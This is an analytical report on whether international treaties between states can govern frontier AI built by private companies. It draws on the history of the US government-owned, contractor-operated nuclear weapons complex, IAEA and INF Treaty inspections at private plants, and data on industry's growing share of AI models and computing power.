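# Private companies rather than states as the leading builders of frontier AI: what this means for international treaties

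## The argument that treaties between states do not fit AI built by companies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train most of these models and sell access to them. A treaty is a written agreement under international law that binds the states that accept it. Companies cannot join one. Since 2023, politicians, scholars and some heads of AI companies have proposed international agencies for frontier AI. A common reply is that such agencies suit things governments make, like nuclear weapons, but not things companies sell.

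Three international agencies often come up in the debate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts their material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, by overseeing the destruction of stockpiles and inspecting chemical sites. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets common standards for international air travel, and its member states impose these on their own airlines and airports.

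In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that the creation of the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI, as the historian Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed a similar agency, but objections came within weeks.

### Who objects, and on what grounds

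Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued from nuclear history that states act together against a threat only once they agree that it is credible and on what it is. He saw no such agreement on AI. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, he also mentioned the dominant role of private enterprises, but as one of several differences between AI and nuclear technology.

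In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) based their case on the physical differences between nuclear weapons and AI, not on the role of companies. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, inspectors can detect even tiny traces of either, and a state that cannot get the material cannot build the weapon. AI is general-purpose software, so they thought that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work on it.

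Klyman and Piliero (2024) give companies a more central role in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They noted that firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two. Even a strict government has no monopoly on the chips, talent and know-how. Because so much money is at stake, they expected firms to look for loopholes, as the chip designer Nvidia had repeatedly done with US export controls.

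Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, based their case on the technology. They argued that AI has far more uses than nuclear fission and no input that states can withhold as they withhold enriched uranium. They also argued that AI's strategic value rises gradually, whereas even a crude bomb transforms a state's position at once. They discussed companies mainly as sellers with a commercial reason to spread their models widely.

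Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, contrast the leading role of governments in the past with that of companies now. They also worry that companies trading off risk against reward will give national interests too little weight. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists the same contrast among the reasons why the time for AI arms control may not have come.

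Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She lists the dominance of private industry among the differences that researchers consistently raise, along with AI's basis in software, its speed, the difficulty of verification and the lack of a shared sense of danger like the one after Hiroshima. She does not count how many works raise it, but she names at least seven that mention the role of industry or of non-state actors, some of them by outside critics of the analogy. Hatz does not think such differences make the comparison useless, since she considers it valuable to learn that a nuclear policy will not transfer to AI.

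The critics themselves recommend treaties between states, or bodies based on such treaties. Horowitz and Kahn favour bodies like ICAO and the International Telecommunication Union, and agreements like the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Afina and Lewis also suggest the telecommunication union. Klyman and Piliero want states to be held responsible for their AI companies, as the Outer Space Treaty does for space companies. Private firms do much of the work in all of these industries. Kissinger and Allison even end by calling for an agency comparable to the IAEA. So these writers do not show, and mostly do not claim, that treaties cannot govern AI built by companies. They think the nuclear regime is a poor template, and most of their reasons would still apply if governments trained every model.

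### The argument in premises

The stronger conclusion, that state-centred agreements fail because companies build the technology, takes a chain of reasoning which a reader has to assemble from several authors:

1. Nuclear weapons were a state activity.
2. Frontier AI is a company activity.
3. Treaties bind only states.
4. States cannot, or will not, make their companies comply.

Therefore models of governance centred on states will fail for frontier AI.

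Treaties bind only states, but this proves very little about AI because it is true of every treaty that deals with an industry. Chemical manufacturers did not sign the Chemical Weapons Convention, and airlines did not sign the convention that established the International Civil Aviation Organization. Private ownership did not defeat either treaty, because states accepted the obligations and imposed them on companies through their own laws. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons enter private chemical plants on that basis.

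The historical contrast also matters less than it seems. As Afina and Lewis describe the IAEA's safeguards, inspectors visit civil sites such as power plants and research reactors to make sure that states without nuclear weapons do not move material into military programmes. The safeguards were never a means of running the superpowers' arsenals. In Japan and elsewhere, electricity companies own some of the inspected plants. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) calls the agency one of the main bodies that ensure companies do not violate international agreements. For the purposes of a treaty, an AI company may have more in common with the operator of a civil reactor than with the Manhattan Project, the US wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

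The argument depends on the claim that states either cannot or will not make their companies comply. These two possibilities need separate evidence, and Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) offers some evidence for both.

The paper argues that governments lack the computing resources, technical expertise and legal authority to test proprietary models independently or compel disclosure, so they rely on what developers report. The UK gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than major laboratories spend in a week. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while one industry estimate puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026. Komaitis (2026) warns in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that governments may come to depend on AI companies for the evidence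 needed to regulate them.

These weaknesses are real, but the figures measure how little governments have decided to spend and are weaker evidence of what they could do. Legislatures can also create legal authority.

On willingness, Chatham House argues that the United States has "no incentive" to constrain its AI industry by treaty, since it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outsiders inspecting confidential model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. The point about the United States is hard to reconcile with the claim that states lack the ability to carry out such a treaty, because a government that can regulate at home whenever it likes already has most of the power the treaty would require.

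Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar who proposed an IAEA-style agency for AI in 2021, writes in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* that most states fear strict rules will drive innovation elsewhere. That fear gives any one state a reason to hold back, but it is arguably also a reason for a treaty, because a rule that binds every likely host country takes away the advantage of moving. Chesterman also complains that international organisations resist including private firms. This makes negotiation harder because the firms hold much of the knowledge, but it does not show that they would disobey what states agreed without them.

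One argument that states will not enforce an AI treaty has little to do with companies. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a US think tank, argues that American firms would more or less comply because of the rule of law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did. It cites as precedents the German government's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet government's violations of nuclear arms control agreements. The obstacle it predicts is a rival government's bad faith, which would be the same if Chinese ministries trained the models themselves.

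Willingness can also change quickly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called on developers to slow down until safety work and outside oversight caught up, and that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had backed the idea without helping to work out the details. In the same month, September 2026, the leaders of more than 30 countries called for mandatory testing before release and for work on a possible new international institution. Komaitis describes the group as mostly European, which limits what its support can achieve, because Europe produced three notable models in 2024, against 40 from the United States and 15 from China, according to Segal, *The AI Balance of Power*.

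### Four meanings of "private"

Some of the argument's appeal comes from the word "private", which can refer to who owns an organisation, who operates it, who pays for it or who decides what it does. A US nuclear weapons laboratory and a US frontier AI company differ on most of these, but not all.

| | Nuclear weapons laboratory | Frontier AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | The federal government | Investors and other shareholders |
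| Who operates it | A company or university under contract | The company itself |
| Who pays for it | The federal government | Investors and customers, some of them government agencies |
| Who decides what it does | The federal government | The company's management, within the law |

A private contractor runs the laboratory, so the claim that nuclear weapons were a state activity is correct about ownership, funding and decisions, but not about operation.

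Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of US government spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private US investment in AI in 2024. But greater private investment does not necessarily put companies in control. Segal writes that Chinese technology firms have their own interests, but the Communist Party is in command. In the United States, control is openly disputed. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk while the US military was still using its model, Claude, in operations in Iran. Segal concludes that whether the firms or the state should govern AI remains an open question.

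A state that joins a treaty promises that certain things will or will not happen under its jurisdiction. It can keep that promise if it can impose a decision when it needs to, whether or not it owns or funds the work. Ownership and funding make this easy, because a government can stop work at its own laboratory by withdrawing the money. To stop work at an AI company, it needs a law, a licence or control over something the company cannot do without.

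### The case that companies are easier to regulate

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds that last kind of control in advanced chips and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to the critics. Training a frontier model takes huge, visible and expensive data centres and a regular supply of the newest chips, so international rules can focus on the five to ten biggest companies. The AI supply chain is narrower than the nuclear one. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

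Belfield expected rising costs to keep the field small. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-2, and he thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030, in a data centre drawing five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. No university, start-up or open-source group could raise the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Chatham House uses its spending figures to show how far regulators have fallen behind, but they are also consistent with Belfield's view. If a single training run may one day need $100 billion, as Altman has projected, very few firms will be left to regulate.

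The mechanism works by controlling who may hold chips. A government requires its developers to give notice of large training runs, secure their systems and submit to testing. If a company refuses, the government can stop it from accumulating the chips it needs. An international agency monitors whether each government's rules meet a common standard. Under a separate pact, which Belfield likens to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without a certified regime may not import advanced chips at all. The threat of losing access to chips gives companies a reason to comply and governments a reason to enforce the rules.

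This directly answers the claim about "cannot or will not", but it leaves a large gap. The threat of losing imports works only on importers, and an American company, Nvidia, dominates chip design. It is hard to see who would cut off the United States, even though the leading chip manufacturer is in Taiwan and depends on machines from the Netherlands.

The record of existing agencies also gives the opposing view some support. Wasil examined how the IAEA and the OPCW handled suspected breaches by Iran, Syria and Russia. Iran secretly started an illegal nuclear programme. Syria violated the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Russian support shielded it from stricter measures in the UN Security Council. The United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but no official OPCW investigation followed. In all three cases the accused was a government. A state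 can use its courts and police against a company that breaks a treaty rule, but no comparable authority exists above states. Wasil chose these cases to show the limits of enforcement against states, so they cannot prove that companies behave better, but they do show that a treaty can fail even when states control the technology.

Belfield acknowledges that his argument would fail if the gains from scale ended, if concentrating enough electricity became difficult, if algorithms improved, or if training could be spread across many sites. Horowitz and Kahn think some of this is already happening. They point to large-scale chip smuggling into China and gains in efficiency, and they expect Chinese firms to catch up in chipmaking eventually. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise judges that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on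 widely accessible hardware in the long run.

Much of the disagreement is about what a treaty would be for. Horowitz and Kahn deny that there is a small set of companies to control "if one wants to limit consequential uses of AI", and most such uses do not need a frontier model. Belfield's claim is only about training the largest models. Both could be right, in which case a treaty on frontier developers might be practicable but leave most uses of AI alone. It would also limit access to any particular capability only until cheaper models had it too. Klyman and Piliero observed in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the frontier were already free to download.

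## Government ownership and private operation of the nuclear weapons complex

Private companies and universities have designed and produced every nuclear warhead in the US arsenal, according to the Department of Energy's guide to its operating contracts, *Discussion of the Origin, Characteristics, and Significance* (2007). They did this on government land, with government money and on its orders. This arrangement is called government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO), and because of it, it is only partly true that nuclear weapons were a state activity.

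### From the wartime contracts to the Atomic Energy Acts

When the US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942, the federal government lacked the scientists and industrial engineers to build a bomb, so it hired organisations that had them. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs. Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the Hanford works in Washington State, whose reactors made plutonium.

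DuPont was reluctant to take on Hanford until a call from President Roosevelt persuaded the company's president, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Critics had called DuPont a war profiteer for selling gunpowder in the First World War, and this time it would accept only one dollar above its costs. It also gave up the patents and promised to leave the bomb business after the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Electric later took over Hanford, but DuPont returned to the bomb business in 1950, when it agreed to build a plant for hydrogen bomb materials on the same terms, again for a one-dollar fee, according to Time's *How to Make a Buck*.

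Roosevelt wanted to control the project through its patents. Officials wrote the transfer of patent rights into new contracts and renegotiated the old ones, according to the Manhattan District's official history.

After the war, Congress moved weapons work from the military to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), as Davis recounts in *GOCO History in DOE*. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the commission ownership of all fissionable material and of nearly every plant that could produce it in quantity. The Act also prohibited patents on atomic weapons and restricted information about how to make them, whoever had discovered it. A company could no longer lawfully enter the business on its own. But the Senate committee behind the bill wanted the "skill and experience of American industry", so the Act let companies run government plants under management contracts.

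The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to build and own power reactors under a federal licence and to patent civil inventions. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to them until a 1964 law allowed private ownership. Nobody could make weapons except on the government's behalf. From then on, the United States had a state-owned weapons complex and a largely private power industry.

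### How a GOCO contract works

*Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman 1988) traces the history of the contract to run Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of warheads. The University of California first ran Sandia as a branch of Los Alamos, but its regents thought a university should not do ordnance work in peacetime and asked to be released from the contract.

In May 1949 President Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to take over Sandia Laboratory. Four months earlier, the Justice Department had sued to break up the combination of laboratories and factories that made AT&T suitable for the job. The company's president, Leroy Wilson, wanted assurances that the contract would not count against AT&T in court, and he insisted that the company take neither profit nor fee. General James McCormack, who negotiated for the Atomic Energy Commission, would have preferred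 to pay a fee so that the commission could criticise the work and make AT&T pay for blunders.

The government owned almost everything of value. Sandia stood on a military reservation, and its buildings and furniture were government property. AT&T's manufacturing arm set up a subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, with $1,000 of capital, which the subsidiary put into savings bonds. Furman repeats a story that in 1979 staff showed a visiting US marshal a box holding the corporation's only asset, a $1,000 bond.

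The staff worked for Sandia Corporation, but few came from its parent company. In November 1949, 14 of the corporation's 1,742 employees were on transfer or loan from AT&T's companies.

The AEC reimbursed the corporation's costs, and Sandia drew directly on a government bank account. The Department of Energy describes a similar system for later contractors, who write cheques that the Treasury covers overnight. Most contractors have taken larger fees than AT&T did. All eight main weapons sites now have contracts that pay a fee on top of costs, and at least part of that fee depends on how the department rates the contractor's performance.

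The government also took on nearly all the risk. AT&T feared that a disaster could cost more than Congress had set aside, and the AEC agreed to cover harm to third parties even when the contractor's negligence caused it. The AEC could refuse reimbursement only for wilful misconduct or bad faith by the officers who controlled the company. In the late 1950s Congress created a general indemnity scheme for nuclear contractors and power companies.

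The AEC also had sole authority to decide whether anyone could patent a Sandia employee's discovery and who would hold the rights. A 1980 law let universities, non-profit bodies and small businesses keep the rights to inventions they made under federal contracts, but the Department of Energy may still keep the rights to inventions from weapons and naval propulsion work.

The government decides what work is to be done and leaves much of the management to the contractor. In a 1951 report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission compared this to the relationship between an industrial company and its branch offices. It said it had full access to information and as much power to supervise as it found necessary. The Department of Energy now usually requires the winning bidder to form a separate company for each site, and that company may take outside work only with permission.

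Because the plant and most of the staff stay, the government can replace a contractor without rebuilding the laboratory. AT&T left Sandia in 1993. A Lockheed Martin subsidiary later held the contract, and then a Honeywell subsidiary won it (Defense Daily, *NNSA Awards Sandia M&O Contract to Honeywell Subsidiary*). The process can be slow. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the NNSA, the Department of Energy agency that now runs the weapons complex, has extended the current operator's contract to September 2027 while it evaluates bids.

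American courts have found these contractors hard to classify. In 1982 the Supreme Court called their agreements "a unique species of contract" and ruled that New Mexico could tax some of the contractors because they were not part of the government. The government could still control how many weapons they built by controlling the orders, the money and the material.

### The complex today and its Soviet counterpart

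By the end of the 1980s, more than 115,000 people worked at 14 US weapons facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024). Contractors now employ about 60,000 people, mostly at eight sites, according to the NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The agency has asked for 1,992 federal staff, about one for every 30 contractor employees.

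The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) spends more than $20 billion a year through nine operating contracts, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration*, a September 2026 report by GAO, the congressional audit office. Eight cover the weapons sites, and the ninth covers the laboratory that develops reactors for the navy. Congress gave the NNSA $25.4 billion in regular funding for the 2026 fiscal year. The agency requested $32.8 billion for 2027, but the House Appropriations Committee approved only $27.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

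The operators in July 2026 come from the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026):

| Site | Main weapons work | Organisations behind the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Warhead design, plutonium cores | Battelle, University of California, Texas A&M University |
| Lawrence Livermore | Warhead design | Bechtel, University of California, Babcock & Wilcox, Amentum |
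| Sandia | Design of non-nuclear parts | Honeywell |
| Kansas City | Manufacture of non-nuclear parts | Honeywell |
| Pantex | Assembly and disassembly | BWXT, Fluor, SOC, Texas A&M University System |
| Savannah River | Tritium | Fluor, Newport News Nuclear |
| Y-12 | Uranium components | Bechtel, Leidos, ATK Launch Systems, SOC |
| Nevada | Experiments without a nuclear explosion | Honeywell, Jacobs, HII Nuclear |

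The Soviet state ran its nuclear weapons complex itself, without private contractors like DuPont or AT&T. A directorate under the Council of Ministers ran the first bomb project. From 1953 the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name was meant to reveal nothing, ran the mines, laboratories and plants, many of them in closed cities. The premise that building nuclear weapons is purely a state activity fits this system very well.

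Private operation of the American weapons complex did not prevent the two superpowers from signing the same arms control treaties, nor did it prevent compliance. American contractors helped dismantle the warheads that the United States had to give up.

### Rocky Flats

State ownership did not guarantee that the work was lawful or safe. The federally owned Rocky Flats plant near Denver made the plutonium cores of warheads. Dow Chemical ran it until 1975, when Rockwell International took over. In June 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes.

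Rockwell responded by suing the government, arguing that it could not fulfil its contract without breaking hazardous waste law because it had nowhere lawful to put the waste. The Department of Energy brought in another contractor, EG&G, at the start of 1990. Two years later Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental offences and paid a fine of $18.5 million.

Rockwell committed the offences, but the department helped create the conditions for them. It owned the plant, ordered the plutonium cores and supervised the contractor. It also maintained, until a court ruled against it in 1984, that the main hazardous waste law did not apply to its weapons plants. Members of the grand jury wanted to indict employees of both Rockwell and the department, but prosecutors charged no individuals. In 2016 Rockwell and Dow settled a lawsuit by neighbouring landowners for $375 million, which the government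 paid because of the indemnity.

Later cases suggest that contractors still had too little to lose. In 2014 a drum of badly packed waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository and closed it for about three years. The laboratory's operator eventually lost its contract, Exchange Monitor reported. It had also lost $57 million, or 90 per cent of its potential performance profit for the year, but this was less than 4 per cent of the government's repair costs, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Light penalties and lax oversight encourage weak safety culture*. The same investigation found that officials had waived $3.3 million of the $7.3 million in safety and misconduct fines they said they could have imposed. Scientific American's *Nuclear Weapons Site Alarms Shut Off, Scientists Inhale Uranium* adds that the rating system used to set contractors' profits put production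 far ahead of safety.

None of these contractors built weapons that the government had not ordered. Ownership gave the government control over output, and production at Rocky Flats stopped in 1989 and never resumed. Ownership was much less useful for finding out how people behaved inside the plant, especially when the officials overseeing it also wanted its product. Some writers have proposed a government-run AI project, which could have the same problem. If a treaty set rules for how developers test their models or guard them against theft, someone independent would still have to check that the rules were followed.

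### Inspectors at private nuclear sites

International inspectors have worked at private civil nuclear plants for decades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use under their jurisdiction, regardless of who owns the plant. In Japan, these safeguards cover both the power companies' reactors and the enrichment plant of Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, whose main shareholders are electricity companies.

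The state first signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Under national law, the operator must then keep accounts of its nuclear material and report them to a national authority, which sends the figures to the agency. Inspectors visit the plant to compare the records with the material, and they use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. If the figures do not add up, the agency takes the matter up with the government, which has to get an answer from the company. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

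As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, the United States did not have to accept International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, but it volunteered its civil facilities under an agreement in force since 1980. If the agency selects a private plant from the eligible list, federal rules require the licence holder to admit inspectors. The agreement excludes activities of direct national security significance. International inspectors therefore have more rights at an American utility's reactor than at the government's warhead plants, which suggests that private ownership is not the main obstacle to inspection.

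In 1988, an arms control treaty made a private American missile plant subject to Soviet monitoring. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Twenty-five Years of the INF Treaty*. The treaty also let each side keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The Americans monitored a state factory at Votkinsk, east of Moscow, while the Soviets monitored a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile.

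*Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* records that the first 22 Soviet inspectors landed in Utah on 2 July 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that other Soviet teams went to sites including the General Dynamics plant in San Diego. At the plant in Magna, Utah, a two-mile double fence enclosed 185 acres, and any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage had to leave by a single road. The plant was still making other rocket motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles passed through the fence each week. Inspectors could watch all departing traffic, search vehicles whose cargo was big enough to be a Pershing II first stage, and patrol the fence.

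The inspectors could not go inside the plant, according to Deseret News' *Work done — Russian inspectors to go home*. This protected the company's other work, though Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah still feared that the inspectors would be trained intelligence agents and worried about the other defence companies nearby. The monitoring continued after the plant passed to Alliant Techsystems, and lasted until May 2001. The American team at Votkinsk also depended on private industry, with a subsidiary of Hughes Aircraft supplying up to 23 of its 30 members.

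Hercules was an easy case in some ways. The US government was the customer for Pershing motors and had agreed to stop buying them, so the company lost no market it could have kept. The inspectors also knew what to look for, since a rocket stage is several metres long and has to leave by road. An AI developer, by contrast, can send a trained model anywhere over a network. A guard at a data centre's gate would not see the model leave, but could count the chips going in.

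Another difficulty, according to Andersson Sundén and his co-authors, is that the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons, whereas sarin has no civilian use. They recommend continuous monitoring through sources such as electricity and chip export data, with on-site inspections as a second layer.

### Restraint without a market to regulate

The US government owned the weapons plants, was their only lawful customer and controlled the secrets, so it could keep a promise to Moscow to build fewer warheads by ordering fewer. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress and the executive branch cut funding, closed some sites and stopped producing material for weapons at the end of the Cold War. In 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on explosive tests, which the Clinton administration extended. Elsewhere, enrichment technology escaped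 state control through the supply network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

The laboratories could still try to influence these decisions. In 1978 the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore lobbied President Carter against a complete test ban. But the contractors did not own the weapons, and once the government had decided, they could not lawfully continue the work for another customer.

Frontier developers own their models and sell access to customers in many countries. A government that promises to limit their work needs the legal authority to stop them and a way to find out what they are doing. It must also be prepared for opposition from investors and customers who stand to lose.

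Governments did all this for civil nuclear power, but the timing made it easier. When Congress opened the reactor business in 1954, the United States had no private reactor industry, and companies accepted licensing as a condition of entry. AI companies had products, investors and customers before governments began to discuss licensing them, so a treaty would have to restrict an existing industry.

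## How AI research moved from publicly funded laboratories to companies

For its first half-century, AI research depended largely on public money. In the late 1950s the US Navy funded the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network. In 1963 the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, began to fund computing research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including its AI group. It later supported Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US agency for basic research, also funded decades of work that led to today's AI, as a former official noted in Tech Policy Press' *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

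Companies also did some important work, though universities trained most of the researchers and produced most of the ideas. AT&T's Bell Labs developed neural networks that read handwritten digits while AT&T was still running the Sandia weapons laboratory. IBM built the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network they had trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Google bought their start-up the following year and the London company DeepMind in 2014. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models.

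### Why companies took over

The main cause was the cost of training. Neural networks kept improving as developers made them larger and trained them on more data, so whoever could buy the most computing power had an advantage. Summit, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge that was among the largest in 2019, cost about $200 million, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Colossus, the most expensive AI supercomputer as of March 2025, belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI, and its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion.

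No university could pay $7 billion, but the US government could have. The sum is just over a quarter of what Congress gave the nuclear weapons agency for 2026. Cost is therefore a better explanation for why universities fell behind than for why the government did.

Researchers also had trouble getting chips. In a 2023 article in *Science*, which MIT Sloan recounts, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson documented industry's growing lead. One of their examples was Canada's national computing platform for researchers, where demand for graphics processors had grown 25-fold since 2013. In recent years the platform could meet only a fifth of that demand. Google, meanwhile, was designing its own AI chips.

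Data probably mattered less at first. Developers trained early language models largely on public web pages, which universities could also copy, rather than on the large amounts of data that internet companies collect from their users. Good data has since become more expensive. In May 2025 the *New York Times* licensed its articles to Amazon for AI training, one of several deals that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes.

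Companies could also outbid universities for staff. OpenAI paid its chief scientist more than $1.9 million in 2016, when it was still a non-profit. Ahmed and his co-authors found that 21 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2004 and almost 70 per cent in 2020. This trend may have reversed. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the Stanford report, records a 22 per cent rise in new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada between 2022 and 2024, with the new graduates taking jobs in academia. Companies still kept their lead in building models, which suggests that computing power now matters more than the number of researchers.

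Revenue from products then reinforced the companies' lead. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes a cycle in which investment paid for better machines, the machines produced more capable models, and the models attracted customers and more investment. OpenAI, founded as a non-profit in 2015, set up a company in 2019 that could offer investors a limited return, so that it could spend more on computing and staff. University and government laboratories have no similar way to turn a successful model into money for the next one.

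### Who builds the models

By the early 2020s, universities were still doing much of the research in AI, but companies were building almost all of the largest models. Ahmed and his co-authors found that papers with at least one industry author rose from 22 per cent of presentations at leading AI conferences in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. Industry's share of the ten largest models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. They measured size by the number of parameters, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. They also found that, across 20 benchmarks, or standard tests, companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model 62 per cent of the time before 2017 and 91 per cent from 2020.

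The Stanford report uses a database of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch's staff choose models by hand, for reasons such as an advance in the state of the art, historical significance or a high number of citations. Of the 95 models they identified for 2025, companies produced 87 (91.6 per cent), companies and universities together produced five, and academia alone produced one.

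Each of these models counts once, whether it leads the field or is notable for another reason, so the count does not directly measure who is at the frontier. It also omits any secret government models and models that companies keep private. The count changes as Epoch adds older models. Segal gave the United States 40 notable models for 2024, yet Stanford describes the American total of 50 for 2025 as a decline, which implies that the 2024 count has since risen above 50. These limitations are unlikely to change the broad result, because the margin of 87 to one is so large.

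A non-profit can still come fairly close with a much smaller model. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3.1 Think has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, and Stanford calls their results comparable on several benchmarks. That overstates the similarity, at least in mathematics, where Stanford's chart shows Olmo 3 scoring about 78 per cent on a competition for school students and the company models scoring more than 91. Public and non-profit laboratories cannot afford to train frontier models, but they can build useful models somewhat behind the frontier.

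### Who owns the computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* classed a machine as private if a company owned it, public if a government or university did, and mixed if the two shared ownership or a government had paid for more than a quarter of a private project. The private share of total performance rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 per cent to 15 per cent. The largest known public machine, El Capitan at the Livermore weapons laboratory, had 22 per cent of the performance of Colossus.

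This dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputers, so the exact shares are uncertain. The shift towards private ownership is much more certain. Governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing machines are probably mostly private. Ownership shares also don't measure access, because a government can rent a company's machines through the cloud.

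Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated how many AI chips the main designers had sold, then used financial reports, analysts' estimates and studies of data centres to work out who had bought them. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter.

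Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) shows that developers often do not own the chips they use. The table gives Epoch's central estimates for the end of 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Computing power in use | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Its parent company |
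| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Rented, mainly from Google and Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million | Mainly its own data centres |

These estimates are rough. DeepMind's figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers.

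A treaty could be easier to verify when AI developers don't own the computers they train on. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on a handful of cloud companies, so a government could require those companies to report large training runs rather than rely on the developer's word alone. This would help less with Google, which develops AI on its own computers.

### Company spending and public budgets in 2026

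Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026, before selling shares to the public. It took in $17 billion in the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. At least $121 billion of its commitments will go to Google by 2033 and at least $110 billion to Amazon by 2036, whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*.

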